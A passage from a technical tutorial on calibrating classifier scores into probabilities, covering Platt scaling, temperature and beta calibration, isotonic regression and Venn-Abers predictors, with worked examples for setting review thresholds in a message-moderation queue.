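Other researchers had estimated the density of scores in each class and then applied Bayes' theorem. Hastie and Tibshirani fitted normal distributions with one shared variance and fixed the curve so that a score of 0 meant a probability of 0.5, which left only the slope to adjust. Giving each class its own variance is more flexible, but then a higher score can mean a lower probability. Suppose violations have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, harmless messages have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, and both classes are equally common. A message scoring 1 gets a probability of 0.77, while one scoring 5 gets 0.06, because harmless messages have the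 wider distribution and so produce more of the extreme scores. Platt avoided this problem by fitting the curve directly to the labels.

### Reading the curve

Take A = −2 and B = 0.5 as the service's curve for the weekly stream:

| Score f | Af + B | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 0.076 | Review |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.378 | Review |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.500 | Review |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.818 | Act |

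A sets the curve's steepness. Each extra point of score multiplies the odds of a violation by e², or about 7.4. If A were −1, each point would multiply the odds by only 2.7, and more messages would get middling probabilities. B moves the curve left or right. The probability reaches 0.5 at a score of −B/A, which is 0.25 here.

To find the score that corresponds to a given probability, the service can use

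f = (ln((1 − p) / p) − B) / A.

The lower probability threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a score of −1.22 and the upper threshold of 0.80 to a score of 0.94, so reviewers see the messages that score between these two values. If the price of a review doubles, the thresholds become 0.10 and 0.60, which correspond to scores of −0.85 and 0.45 by the same formula.

The curve keeps the messages in the same order, but it can change which of them seem most doubtful. An SVM's boundary is at a score of 0, so a team using raw scores might consider a message at 0 more doubtful than one at 0.4. The curve gives these messages probabilities of 0.378 and 0.574, so the one at 0.4 is closer to even odds. The scores nearest 0 have the probabilities nearest 0.5 only when B is zero. With the service's costs, settling a message automatically is most expensive at p = 0.20, which is a score of −0.44.

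### Choosing A and B

The fit looks for the A and B that minimise the total cross-entropy loss on the calibration set,

−Σ [tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where tᵢ is the target for message i. For the moment, let the target be 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless message. Lin and colleagues give the slopes of this loss:

- with respect to A: Σ fᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ)
- with respect to B: Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ).

Both slopes are zero at the minimum. Because the second slope is zero, the average fitted probability equals the average target. With targets of 0 and 1, that average is the base rate of the calibration set, so the fitted probabilities sum to the number of violations even if the Platt curve is badly shaped. Comparing the two totals is therefore a useful check only on messages that were not used to fit the curve.

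The first condition requires the errors, each multiplied by its score, to sum to zero. Large errors can still remain. Suppose the messages have scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the curve predicts 5 too many violations at −1, 10 too few at 0 and 5 too many at 1. These errors satisfy both conditions, so no other Platt curve has a lower loss, and only a map with a different shape could remove them.

A small example can be solved by hand. Take 200 documents with only two different scores:

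| Score | Documents | Positive | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 160 | 4 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 40 | 16 | 0.400 |

The curve has two parameters, so it can match both frequencies exactly. Their log odds are −3.66 and −0.41, so B − A = 3.66 and B + A = 0.41, which gives A = −1.63 and B = 2.03. With many different scores, the curve can't pass through every observed frequency, and a computer has to search for the values of A and B that fit best.

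### Softened targets

Platt doesn't use targets of exactly 1 and 0. If the calibration set has N₊ positive and N₋ negative documents, the targets are

- (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for a positive document
- 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a negative one.

With 20 positives and 180 negatives, the target probabilities are 0.955 for positives and 0.0055 for negatives. The formulas for these targets match Laplace's rule of succession. If all 20 trials so far have succeeded, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 21/22, or 0.955.

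Softening makes the curve a little flatter. In the example with 200 documents, A changes from −1.63 to −1.52 and B from 2.03 to 1.99. The average target rises from 0.1000 to 0.1004, so the average fitted probability is negligibly higher than the base rate.

The softened targets matter much more when the scores separate the classes perfectly. Suppose all 20 positives score 1 and all 180 negatives score −1. With targets of 1 and 0, making the curve steeper always lowers the loss, because it moves the positives' probabilities closer to 1 and the negatives' closer to 0. The search would push A toward minus infinity and stop only at a limit set in the software. The curve would become a step, even though 200 messages are too few to show that messages scoring just above the step are certain violations.

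With softened targets, the loss is lowest when the positives get a probability of 0.955 and the negatives 0.0055, which happens at A = −4.12 and B = 1.08. A new document with a score of 0 then gets a probability of 0.25, and the review band covers scores from −0.45 to 0.60.

Lin and colleagues prove that the best values of A and B are finite whenever the targets lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the scores aren't all equal. With such targets, the loss for a document grows without limit as its probability approaches either 0 or 1, and very large values of A or B push at least one document's probability towards one of those extremes.

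Some software leaves the targets at 0 and 1. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) note in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that this is common, and do so themselves. With the service's full set of 100 violations and 1,900 harmless messages, the softened targets are 0.990 and 0.0005, so using 0 and 1 instead changes little as long as the classes overlap. Using 0 and 1 is riskier when the service fits five separate maps to 20 violations each, because the classes are more likely to be perfectly separated with so few violations.

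### A reliable way to compute the fit

Platt published pseudocode for the search, but Lin and colleagues found several faults in it. One loop used the last document's target for every document, so it computed the wrong loss. The rule for choosing the size of each step didn't guarantee that the search would reach the minimum. The code also had to treat the logarithm of 0 as −200, because rounding often produced zeros.

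Most of these zeros came from subtracting p from 1. With A = −64, B = 0 and a score of 1, the true value of 1 − p is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. An ordinary program stores p as exactly 1 and computes 1 − p as 0. Lin and colleagues avoid the subtraction by rewriting the loss. With z = Af + B, the loss for one document is

- t·z + ln(1 + exp(−z)) if z ≥ 0
- (t − 1)·z + ln(1 + exp(z)) if z < 0.

The exponential in these formulas is never larger than 1, so it can't overflow, which means exceeding the largest number the computer can store.

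They also replaced the search with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose each step. The loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a minimum that is only locally the best. Their procedure is, in short:

```
t = (N1+1)/(N1+2) for positives, 1/(N0+2) for negatives
A = 0,  B = ln((N0+1)/(N1+1))
repeat at most 100 times:
    z = A*f + B for every document
    compute p and q = 1-p from z without subtracting
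    gA = sum(f*(t-p)),  gB = sum(t-p)
    if |gA| and |gB| are both below 0.00001: finish
    H = [ sum(f*f*p*q)  sum(f*p*q) ]
        [ sum(f*p*q)    sum(p*q)   ]
    add 1e-12 to both diagonal entries of H
    (dA, dB) = -(inverse of H) * (gA, gB)
    try the full step (dA, dB), then 1/2, 1/4, ...
        until the loss falls by enough
    if the step gets below 1e-10: report failure
    add the accepted step to A and B
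```

To get q without subtracting, the program computes exp(−|z|) / (1 + exp(−|z|)) and 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)). When z is positive, the first is p and the second is q. When z is negative, they swap. The tiny addition to H keeps the method working if all the scores are equal. The scores then contain no information, and every document gets the same probability.

On the 200 documents with two scores, the search starts at A = 0 and B = 2.15. The first three steps lead to (−1.91, 1.05), (−1.36, 2.02) and (−1.52, 1.98), and after that neither A nor B changes by more than 0.01.

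Lin and colleagues compared Platt's method with the new one on SVM scores from two public data sets, using 110 SVM settings for each. They first corrected the loss in Platt's code. On one data set, both methods reached the same loss in about six steps. On the other, Platt's method caused an average of 589 overflow errors per fit, while the new method caused none, and Platt's final loss was slightly higher (158.62 against 157.83). The widely used SVM library LIBSVM adopted the new method, so most users will never encounter these problems, but people who program the fit from the formula alone may encounter them.

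Even when the search succeeds, the curve that best fits the calibration set can be far from the true one. The matrix H gives a rough measure of this uncertainty. Of the 160 documents with a score of −1, 4 were positive, and an approximate 95% interval for the probability at that score runs from 0.9% to 6.5%. The service's lower threshold of 5% lies inside that interval, so we can't tell from these 200 documents whether messages with that score should be passed or reviewed. The number of violations near the threshold limits the precision, and a smooth curve can hide how few there are.

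### Evidence from SVMs and a theorem

Platt tested the method on three data sets, comparing an SVM with a fitted curve to a model of the same general kind that learns probabilities directly by minimising a likelihood-based loss. The two gave probabilities of similar quality, and neither was consistently better. The SVM's scores still take less computation because they depend on only some of the training examples.

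The curve often reduced classification errors too. It keeps the order of the scores, so it can reduce errors only by moving the cut-off. When both kinds of error are equally serious, an SVM's own cut-off is 0, but in the experiments p = 0.5 fell at a score of −0.17. Three data sets are limited evidence for a general claim, and Platt judged the methods by error rates and likelihood, which don't show how reliable the probabilities are near a threshold such as 0.05.

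A more recent result gives conditions under which nothing better than a Platt curve exists. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, study classifiers that score a case by a weighted sum of its features. When the number of features is comparable to the number of training examples, ordinary logistic regression tends to be overconfident. Their theorem says that Platt scaling corrects this if

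- the features follow a normal distribution
- the true probability depends on a weighted sum of the features through a cumulative normal curve, which is also S-shaped
- the fitted map uses that same curve in place of the logistic one
- the training set stays fixed while the calibration set grows without limit
- the best A and B lie within the bounded region that the fit searches.

Under these conditions the fitted probabilities converge to probabilities that are exactly calibrated and have the lowest expected Brier score and cross-entropy loss of any computed from the classifier's score alone. The logistic curve is close to a rescaled cumulative normal curve, so the result should hold approximately for ordinary Platt scaling. In an illustration with a logistic curve, 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features, the fitted curves approached the ideal one as the calibration set grew.

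The theorem also relates the slope to how well the classifier has learned. If θ is the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, the ideal steepness is proportional to

cos θ / √(1 + a² sin² θ),

where a describes the steepness of the true curve. If the weights are exactly right, θ is zero and the expression equals 1. At 60 degrees, with a = 0.63 (the value that best imitates a logistic curve), it is about 0.44. At 90 degrees the classifier has learned nothing, the curve is flat, and every case gets the base rate. A flat fitted curve can therefore be the right one for a weak classifier.

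The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the service. Word counts don't follow the normal distribution it assumes, although Li and Sur's experiments suggest that the results tolerate some departures from it. The size of the calibration set is a bigger problem, because the set has 100 violations and the theorem assumes an unlimited supply.

### Classifiers that already give probabilities

Platt designed the curve for scores that can take any value, but many classifiers return a probability between 0 and 1. The service could put that probability into the formula as f or convert it to log odds first, and Phelps and colleagues show that the choice matters.

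They consider a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right for a sample like the service's, with every positive case but only a share of the negative ones. The probabilities then need only the base-rate correction, which a Platt curve with log odds as its input makes exactly, with A = −1 and B = 0.95. With raw probabilities as input, no values of A and B are right everywhere. For example, the curve that is correct at 0.10 and 0.85 gives these results:

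| Classifier's probability | Correct for the stream | Platt curve on raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.82 |

Because its input must lie between 0 and 1, this curve gives only probabilities between 0.025 and 0.83. If the cost of a wrongful action rose to 10, the service would act only on probabilities above 0.90, which no message could reach. Such a curve may still look like a success, because the uncorrected probabilities are so inflated that almost any fit improves them.

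Raw probabilities are the right input when a classifier pushes its probabilities towards the middle, for example by giving 0.7 to messages of which 88% are violations. Phelps and colleagues prove that if the true probability is an S-shaped logistic function of the classifier's probability, Platt scaling on the raw probabilities can be exactly right, even after the sampling. When neither form fits, they recommend a more flexible curve on the log odds.

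Log odds are the better input for most modern classifiers. With this input, A = −1 and B = 0 leave every probability unchanged, so an already calibrated classifier can stay calibrated. Values of A between −1 and 0 correct overconfidence. With A = −0.5 and B = 0, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.01 becomes 0.09. Phelps and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation study by Ojeda and colleagues in which converting to log odds generally improved calibration. A builder who is unsure can try both inputs and compare their cross-entropy losses on messages that weren't used to fit either curve.

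A stated probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds, so the software has to clip it first, and the clipping limit affects the fit. A few violations with extremely low scores can flatten the whole curve, so the service should check their labels before fitting.

### Two tests on language models

Platt scaling is an obvious way to correct the probabilities that language models state in words. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score from always answering 0.5. Their stated probabilities were generally too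 low, which changing B can correct.

Platt scaling brought such models close to the calibration of Ibis0, a group of models the researchers had trained specifically for this task. The best Ibis0 model also had a higher AUROC, 0.820, and recalibration can't remove that difference. Igoe and colleagues add that Platt scaling needs labelled cases, so it can't replace training where none exist. Models that stated their probabilities in words used fewer than 100 different values in about 13,000 answers, so a review queue based on them could adjust its thresholds only in coarse steps.

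In another test, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast the answers to 1,587 questions about future events. Platt scaling made these forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. When a Platt curve is fitted with log odds as input and targets of 0 and 1, it can't have a higher cross-entropy loss than the original probabilities on the cases used to fit it, because the fit could leave those probabilities unchanged. The loss can still rise on new cases, or if the curve's slope comes from somewhere else.

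The scaled forecasts were also less consistent with one another. When a set of outcomes covers every possibility and only one can happen, their probabilities should add up to 1. Platt scaling increased violations of this rule and its two-outcome version by 28%, because it changes each probability separately. If three such outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, multiplying their log odds by 1.7 gives 0.50, 0.19 and 0.09, which add up to only 0.78. The messaging service has two classes, so it can calibrate the probability of a violation and subtract it from 1. A service that sorts messages into fraud, threats and harmless messages would have to rescale the three probabilities after calibrating them separately, and then check their calibration again.

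## When to use a different calibration method

Some classifiers need a map with a different shape from a Platt curve, and some need no map at all.

### Leaving the probabilities alone

Platt scaling can make a well-calibrated classifier worse. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, point out that the family of logistic curves doesn't include the identity function, which leaves every probability as it is. A Platt curve that takes raw probabilities as input therefore has to change them, even if they are right.

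The five groups of messages in the example week have calibrated probabilities. Suppose the service labels all 10,000 messages and fits a Platt curve to the raw probabilities. The best fit has A = −10.0 and B = 5.56:

| Calibrated probability | Messages | After the curve | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9,000 | 0.004 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.01 | 700 | 0.004 | Pass | Pass |
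| 0.20 | 100 | 0.028 | Review | Pass |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.61 | Review | Review |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.98 | Act | Act |

The service now passes the 100 messages at 0.20. The 20 violations among them cost 400, whereas reviewing all 100 messages cost 100, so the week's cost rises from 725 to 1,025. The Brier score barely changes, rising from 0.0070 to 0.0073. More labels wouldn't help, because no Platt curve on raw probabilities has the right shape. With log odds as the input, the fit would return the original probabilities, although chance can still move A and B away from the right values when the calibration set is small.

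In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. Neural networks, logistic regression and bagged trees (which average many decision trees) were well calibrated without correction. Calibrating them helped little or not at all, and it made the neural networks slightly worse because the Platt curves fitted badly near 0 and 1.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, revised the finding about neural networks. On images in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had 16.5%. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still lower the loss on those cases by making the network more confident. During one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while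 the cross-entropy loss on the same images rose.

Some of the networks in that study still needed no correction. A classifier that sorted Reuters news articles into eight topics had an ECE of 0.85%. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method than Platt scaling, raised it to 1.15%, though a difference this small may be due to chance.

The service should therefore include the unchanged probabilities when it compares maps. It can cross-validate each option and compare the cross-entropy loss, the Brier score and the counts near 0.05 and 0.80. If no map clearly beats the original probabilities, the service should keep them, because it then has one less part to maintain. It still has to correct them for the stream's base rate if the classifier learned from a sample with too many violations. An SVM always needs a map because its scores aren't probabilities.

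### Lopsided scores

Text classifiers often produce scores that a Platt curve fits badly. Bennett, in *Using Asymmetric Distributions to Improve Classifier Probabilities*, notes that typical parametric methods assume that scores are distributed symmetrically within each class. But the scores of documents that have nothing to do with a topic can be spread very differently from the scores of documents that are hard to judge. In the revised 2003 version, Bennett tested asymmetric models on the output of two text classifiers. One of the models performed better than the standard approaches and added only a few parameters.

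In an asymmetric model, the density of each class's scores can fall exponentially from its peak, at a different rate on each side. The log odds, plotted against the score, then consist of up to three straight pieces that meet at the two peaks. The middle piece, where the classes overlap, is the steepest. Platt scaling fits the log odds with a single straight line, so it can't match all three slopes.

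Suppose the log odds of fraud follow the service's curve (A = −2, B = 0.5) up to a score of 0, but rise by only 0.5 per point above 0. This could happen if banks send customers fraud warnings, which use the same words as fraudulent messages and also get high scores.

| Score | True probability | Platt curve that fits the low scores | Platt curve that fits the high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
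| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

With the first curve, the service removes messages at a score of 1 without review, although half of them are harmless. With the second, it sends reviewers many messages at −2 that it should pass. A fitted curve would fall between the two and be wrong at both ends. Its reliability diagram would show points above the diagonal in some places and below it in others.

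### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is simpler than Platt scaling. It divides the log odds by a single number T, the temperature:

new log odds = old log odds / T.

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. At T = 2, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.10 becomes 0.25. For two classes, this is a Platt curve on log odds with A = −1/T and B = 0, and the fit again minimises cross-entropy loss. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), the statistician David Cox seems to have been the first to use this adjustment, in 1958, as a test of calibration. He treated a fitted temperature far from 1 as evidence that the probabilities varied too much or too little.

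Temperature scaling assumes that the classifier is overconfident or underconfident to the same degree on both sides of 0.5. It has no shift term, so it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Suppose a classifier was trained on too high a proportion of violations. Of the messages it scores at 0.10, 2% are violations, and of those it scores at 0.90, 62% are. A temperature of 0.56 corrects the first score but raises the second to 0.98. Correcting for the base rate fixes both scores here, so the service should do that first and fit a temperature only if the results are still too extreme or too cautious.

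No probability crosses 0.5 either, so accuracy at that cut-off doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of a classifier's logits always keeps the predicted class. Keeping it matters to an organisation that acts on the most probable class, but the messaging service makes no decision at 0.5.

Temperature scaling can fail when the calibration set is small. If the classifier makes no errors on that set at a cut-off of 0.5, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, so the fit pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping the temperature at 1 or above or smoothing the fit slightly, much as Platt's softened targets do.

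### Beta calibration

Beta calibration adds a third parameter, so that the two ends of the scale can need different corrections. For a classifier's probability p, the new log odds are

a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c,

where a and b can't be negative. Near 0, ln(1 − p) is almost zero, so a controls the correction there. Near 1, b controls it. If a and b are equal, the formula is a Platt curve on log odds, and with a = b = 1 and c = 0 it leaves every probability unchanged.

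With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91 while 0.01 stays at 0.01. This suits a classifier that is overconfident about violations but right about harmless messages. Temperature scaling can't make that correction, and a Platt curve on log odds that matched both points would be worse between them.

The formula follows from assuming that each class's probabilities have a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that can be heavily skewed. Kull and colleagues found such skew in the scores of many classifiers, including naive Bayes and AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. Beta calibration did better on both than a logistic curve, which could make the probabilities worse than the original scores. The formula needs inputs between 0 and 1, so the service would have to convert an SVM's margins to that range first.

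### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It finds the map from scores to probabilities that satisfies this condition with the lowest squared error on the calibration set. It sorts the documents by score and uses each document's label as its first probability estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no estimate is higher than the next.

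With five messages, two of them violations, the procedure takes two steps:

| Score | −2.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first pooling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second pooling | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The violation at −0.8 comes before a harmless message at 0.3, so the procedure pools them and gives both their average, 0.50. The next message, at 0.9, is also harmless and has an estimate of 0. This is lower than 0.50, so the procedure pools all three messages and gives each 0.33. The estimates now never fall as the score rises, so the procedure stops.

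The result is a step function, which can follow the lopsided scores described above. But all messages within a step's range of scores get the same probability, so reviewers with limited time can rank them only by going back to the raw scores.

In isotonic regression, the first and last steps often have probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. If the 300 lowest-scoring messages in the calibration set contain no violations, every new message in that score range gets a probability of 0. One violation among those new messages makes the cross-entropy loss infinite unless the software clips the probabilities. A variant called centred isotonic regression joins the centres of the steps with straight lines. This preserves most of the ranking but doesn't remove the zeros.

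### Venn-Abers predictors

Venn-Abers predictors use isotonic regression to show how much a probability depends on a single label. For each new message, the method fits the staircase twice, once with the message added to the calibration set as harmless and once with it added as a violation. This gives two probabilities for the message, p₀ and p₁, which the user can combine into one:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

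Ordinary isotonic regression, fitted to the five messages above, gives a new message with a score of 2.5 a probability of 1, because the highest-scoring message in the calibration set was a violation. If the new message is labeled harmless, the procedure pools it with the violation at 1.6, so p₀ is 0.50. If it is labeled a violation, p₁ is 1. The combined probability is 1/1.5 = 0.67, which is a more reasonable estimate from five labels.

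If new messages come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the probability computed with a message's true label is calibrated. Nobody knows that label in advance, but the gap between p₀ and p₁ can show that the calibration set is too small for a clear decision. If p₀ is 0.03 and p₁ is 0.07, for example, the set is too small to settle whether the message belongs above or below the service's lower threshold. The combined probability is 0.067, so the message goes to a reviewer. When both values are small, the combined probability is close to the higher one, which makes the method cautious about rare violations.

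### How many labels a flexible map needs

A flexible map is more likely to fit noise in the calibration set. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested this by varying the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases, doubling it each time. With fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, Platt scaling had a lower squared error than isotonic regression for all nine learning methods in this experiment. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was as good or better.

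The better calibration method also depended on the shape of the distortion. SVMs and boosted trees pushed their predictions towards the middle, which gave S-shaped reliability diagrams that a Platt curve fitted well. For these models, Platt scaling and isotonic regression were almost equally good on large calibration sets. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which produced the opposite shape, and isotonic regression was better for it once there were enough cases.

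These figures are numbers of cases, but a service with rare violations should count positives. On average, 27% of the cases in the eight problems were positive, so 200 to 1,000 cases would contain about 55 to 270 positives. The messaging service has 2,000 labelled messages, which would be enough for isotonic regression, but only 100 of them are violations, which is in the range where Platt scaling may still be better. This conversion is rough, because the study didn't vary the share of positives separately.

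### Two large comparisons from 2026

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five calibration methods to 21 classifiers on 30 two-class data sets. All the data were tables, such as financial or medical records. The averages below compare each calibrated classifier with its uncalibrated version:

| Method | Average change in cross-entropy loss | Share of cases where the loss improved | Average change in Brier score |
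|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | Smaller than for isotonic regression |
| Isotonic regression | Slight increase | Not reported in the main results | −3.7% |

Platt scaling lowered the average loss, but it lowered the loss in only about half of individual cases. A few very bad classifiers can produce this pattern, since correcting them greatly lowers the average. The strongest classifiers, including CatBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, seldom benefited from any calibration method.

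Part of the harm may come from training the calibrated classifiers on fewer cases, since the researchers took the calibration set out of the training data. They also ran no significance tests, so the small difference between Venn-Abers and beta calibration is weak evidence for preferring either.

*CalArena* avoids the problem of unequal training data by applying every method to the stored predictions of the same trained models. It includes 1,159 two-class experiments, each with one model and one data set. Of these, 832 use older models on tables, 314 use newer models on tables and 13 use image classifiers. The table gives the average reduction in the Brier score, with each method's rank among 20 entries, one of which is the unchanged model:

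| Method | Older models, tables | Newer models, tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on log odds | 0.0030 (6th) | 0.0025 (2nd) | 0.034 (2nd) |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 (4th) | 0.0025 (3rd) | 0.032 (6th) |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 (9th) | 0.0016 (9th) | 0.035 (1st) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 (12th) | 0.0015 (10th) | 0.030 (8th) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 (11th) | 0.0014 (11th) | 0.028 (12th) |
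| Platt scaling on raw probabilities | 0.0016 (13th) | 0.0005 (14th) | 0.011 (16th) |

The benchmark's main ranking orders methods by the share of rivals each one beats, averaged over the three groups. The top three were Platt scaling on log odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to the Platt formula. On tabular data, the gains were small and their confidence intervals included zero. With the older models, even the best method beat only about 60% of its rivals, while the unchanged model beat about 50%. The image classifiers benefited much more.

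Other measures would have led to different choices. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score in all three groups but raised the average cross-entropy loss by 0.16, 0.03 and 0.23, which typically happens when a method gives probabilities at or near 0 and 1. For the older models on tabular data, a vendor who chose a method by ECE alone could have picked sorting cases into ten equal-sized bins, which reduced ECE the most but had the worst Brier score of all 20 entries.

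The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results for Platt scaling, perhaps largely because of the input it was given. Manokhin and Grønhaug fit the curve to the classifier's uncalibrated score. If that score was a probability rather than log odds, their weak results for Platt scaling match its low rank on raw probabilities in *CalArena*. Both benchmarks support beta calibration, which avoids this problem by converting probabilities to logarithms itself.

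### From tables and images to text

Neither benchmark tested text classifiers, and *CalArena* lists language models among the gaps in its coverage. The eight problems from 2005 also used non-text data, including census records, printed letters described by numbers, and medical data.

Guo and colleagues tested four document tasks, using networks that are small by today's standards. Temperature scaling was the best method overall on images, but on text it was only about as good as the others. On news articles in 20 categories, it lowered ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%, while simple binning lowered it to 3.6%. On film reviews with two classes, it lowered ECE from 6.6% to 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for isotonic regression. These figures measure the calibration of confidence in the chosen label, so they give little information about probabilities near 0.05.

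Calibration maps use only scores and labels, not the documents, so results that follow from the maps' mathematics should also hold for text: log odds are usually a better input than raw probabilities, isotonic regression can produce zeros, and flexible maps need more labels. The size of the gains and the order of the leading methods depend on how the scores are distributed, and Bennett's work is a reason to expect more lopsided scores in text. The service should use its own held-out messages to choose between methods that rank close together in the benchmarks.

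### Choosing a method

The choice also depends on the number of classes. With three or more, a service can fit one curve per class and rescale the results. On three-class data sets in *CalArena*, the best method of this kind did slightly better than the best joint method, which adjusts all classes together. The joint method overtook it as the number of classes grew, but it relies on penalties that keep its many parameters small. Matrix scaling, another joint method, has thousands of parameters for 100 classes. Without strong penalties, it raised the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling, which has one parameter, lowered it to 1.3%.

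With 100 labelled violations and two classes, the messaging service would compare the unchanged probabilities, Platt scaling on log odds and beta calibration. The numbers of positives below are rough guides, and the reliability diagram should come from probabilities already corrected for the base rate:

| Labelled positives | Reliability diagram | Classes | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Close to the diagonal, allowing for chance | Any number | No change |
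| Fewer than 50 | Equally overconfident or underconfident on both sides of 0.5 | 2 | Temperature scaling |
| Fewer than 50 | Too high or too low throughout | 2 | Platt scaling on log odds, with softened targets |
| 50 to 300 | Smooth S-shape or its opposite | 2 | Platt scaling on log odds |
| 50 to 300 | Wrong mainly at one end | 2 | Beta calibration |
| More than 300 | Rising but irregular | 2 | Venn-Abers, or isotonic regression with clipping |
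| At least 50 in each class | Different errors in different classes | 3 to 5 | One Platt curve per class, then rescaling |
| Few in some classes | Overconfident or underconfident overall | 3 or more | Temperature scaling |

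## Setting the thresholds and testing the queue

With calibrated probabilities, the service can forecast how many errors a pair of thresholds will cause before any reviewer starts work. The expected number of misses is the sum of p over the messages it passes, and the expected number of wrongful actions is the sum of 1 − p over the messages it acts on.

Take a week with much more fraud than in the earlier example. At thresholds of 0.05 and 0.80, the 10,000 messages divide as follows:

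| Decision | Messages | Mean probability | Expected violations | Expected errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7,000 | 0.01 | 70 | 70 misses | 1,400 |
| Review | 2,500 | 0.25 | 625 | None, if reviewers are perfect | 2,500 |
| Act | 500 | 0.95 | 475 | 25 wrongful actions | 125 |

On average, the week should cost 4,025, compared with 10,000 for reviewing everything and 23,400 for passing everything. If the messages are independent, the number of misses will be between about 54 and 86 in 95% of such weeks. Batches of near-identical messages widen the range, because the service tends to catch or miss a whole batch together.

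The forecast can also allow for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers misjudge 10% of violations and 10% of harmless messages, they will clear about 63 violations and remove about 188 harmless messages. These mistakes raise the cost to about 6,200, and reviewers will have seen almost half of all the missed violations.

Managers also need to know how many reviewers to hire. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one person screened 1,131 titles and abstracts of research papers at 57.7 an hour, not counting breaks and training. At that speed, 2,500 messages take about 43 hours, so one reviewer working 40 hours a week would fall behind by about 190 messages every week. More generally, Singh and colleagues state that the backlog grows without limit unless cases reach the queue more slowly than the reviewers can handle them.

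These calculations depend on accurate probabilities. If 2% of the passed messages are violations instead of the forecast 1%, the misses double to 140 and the weekly cost rises by 1,400. The service therefore has to test the forecast against labels.

### Curves of error against coverage

Many organisations set an accuracy target, such as requiring 99% of automatic decisions to be right, instead of putting a price on each error. To see how much work a target allows them to automate, an evaluator sorts labelled cases by the classifier's confidence, highest first, and plots the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on against coverage. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with establishing the framework for this trade-off in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv with extending it to deep neural networks in 2017.

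*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives an example from hospital records, where a model is right in only 34.8% of all cases:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

A hospital that wanted 93% accuracy could automate only 3% of its cases. Whether that is worth doing depends on the volume. At 100,000 cases a month, the hospital would automate 3,000.

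The messaging service needs two curves because a single curve would count all errors equally, and a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful action. One curve should show violations among the messages the service passes, and the other should show harmless messages among those it acts on.

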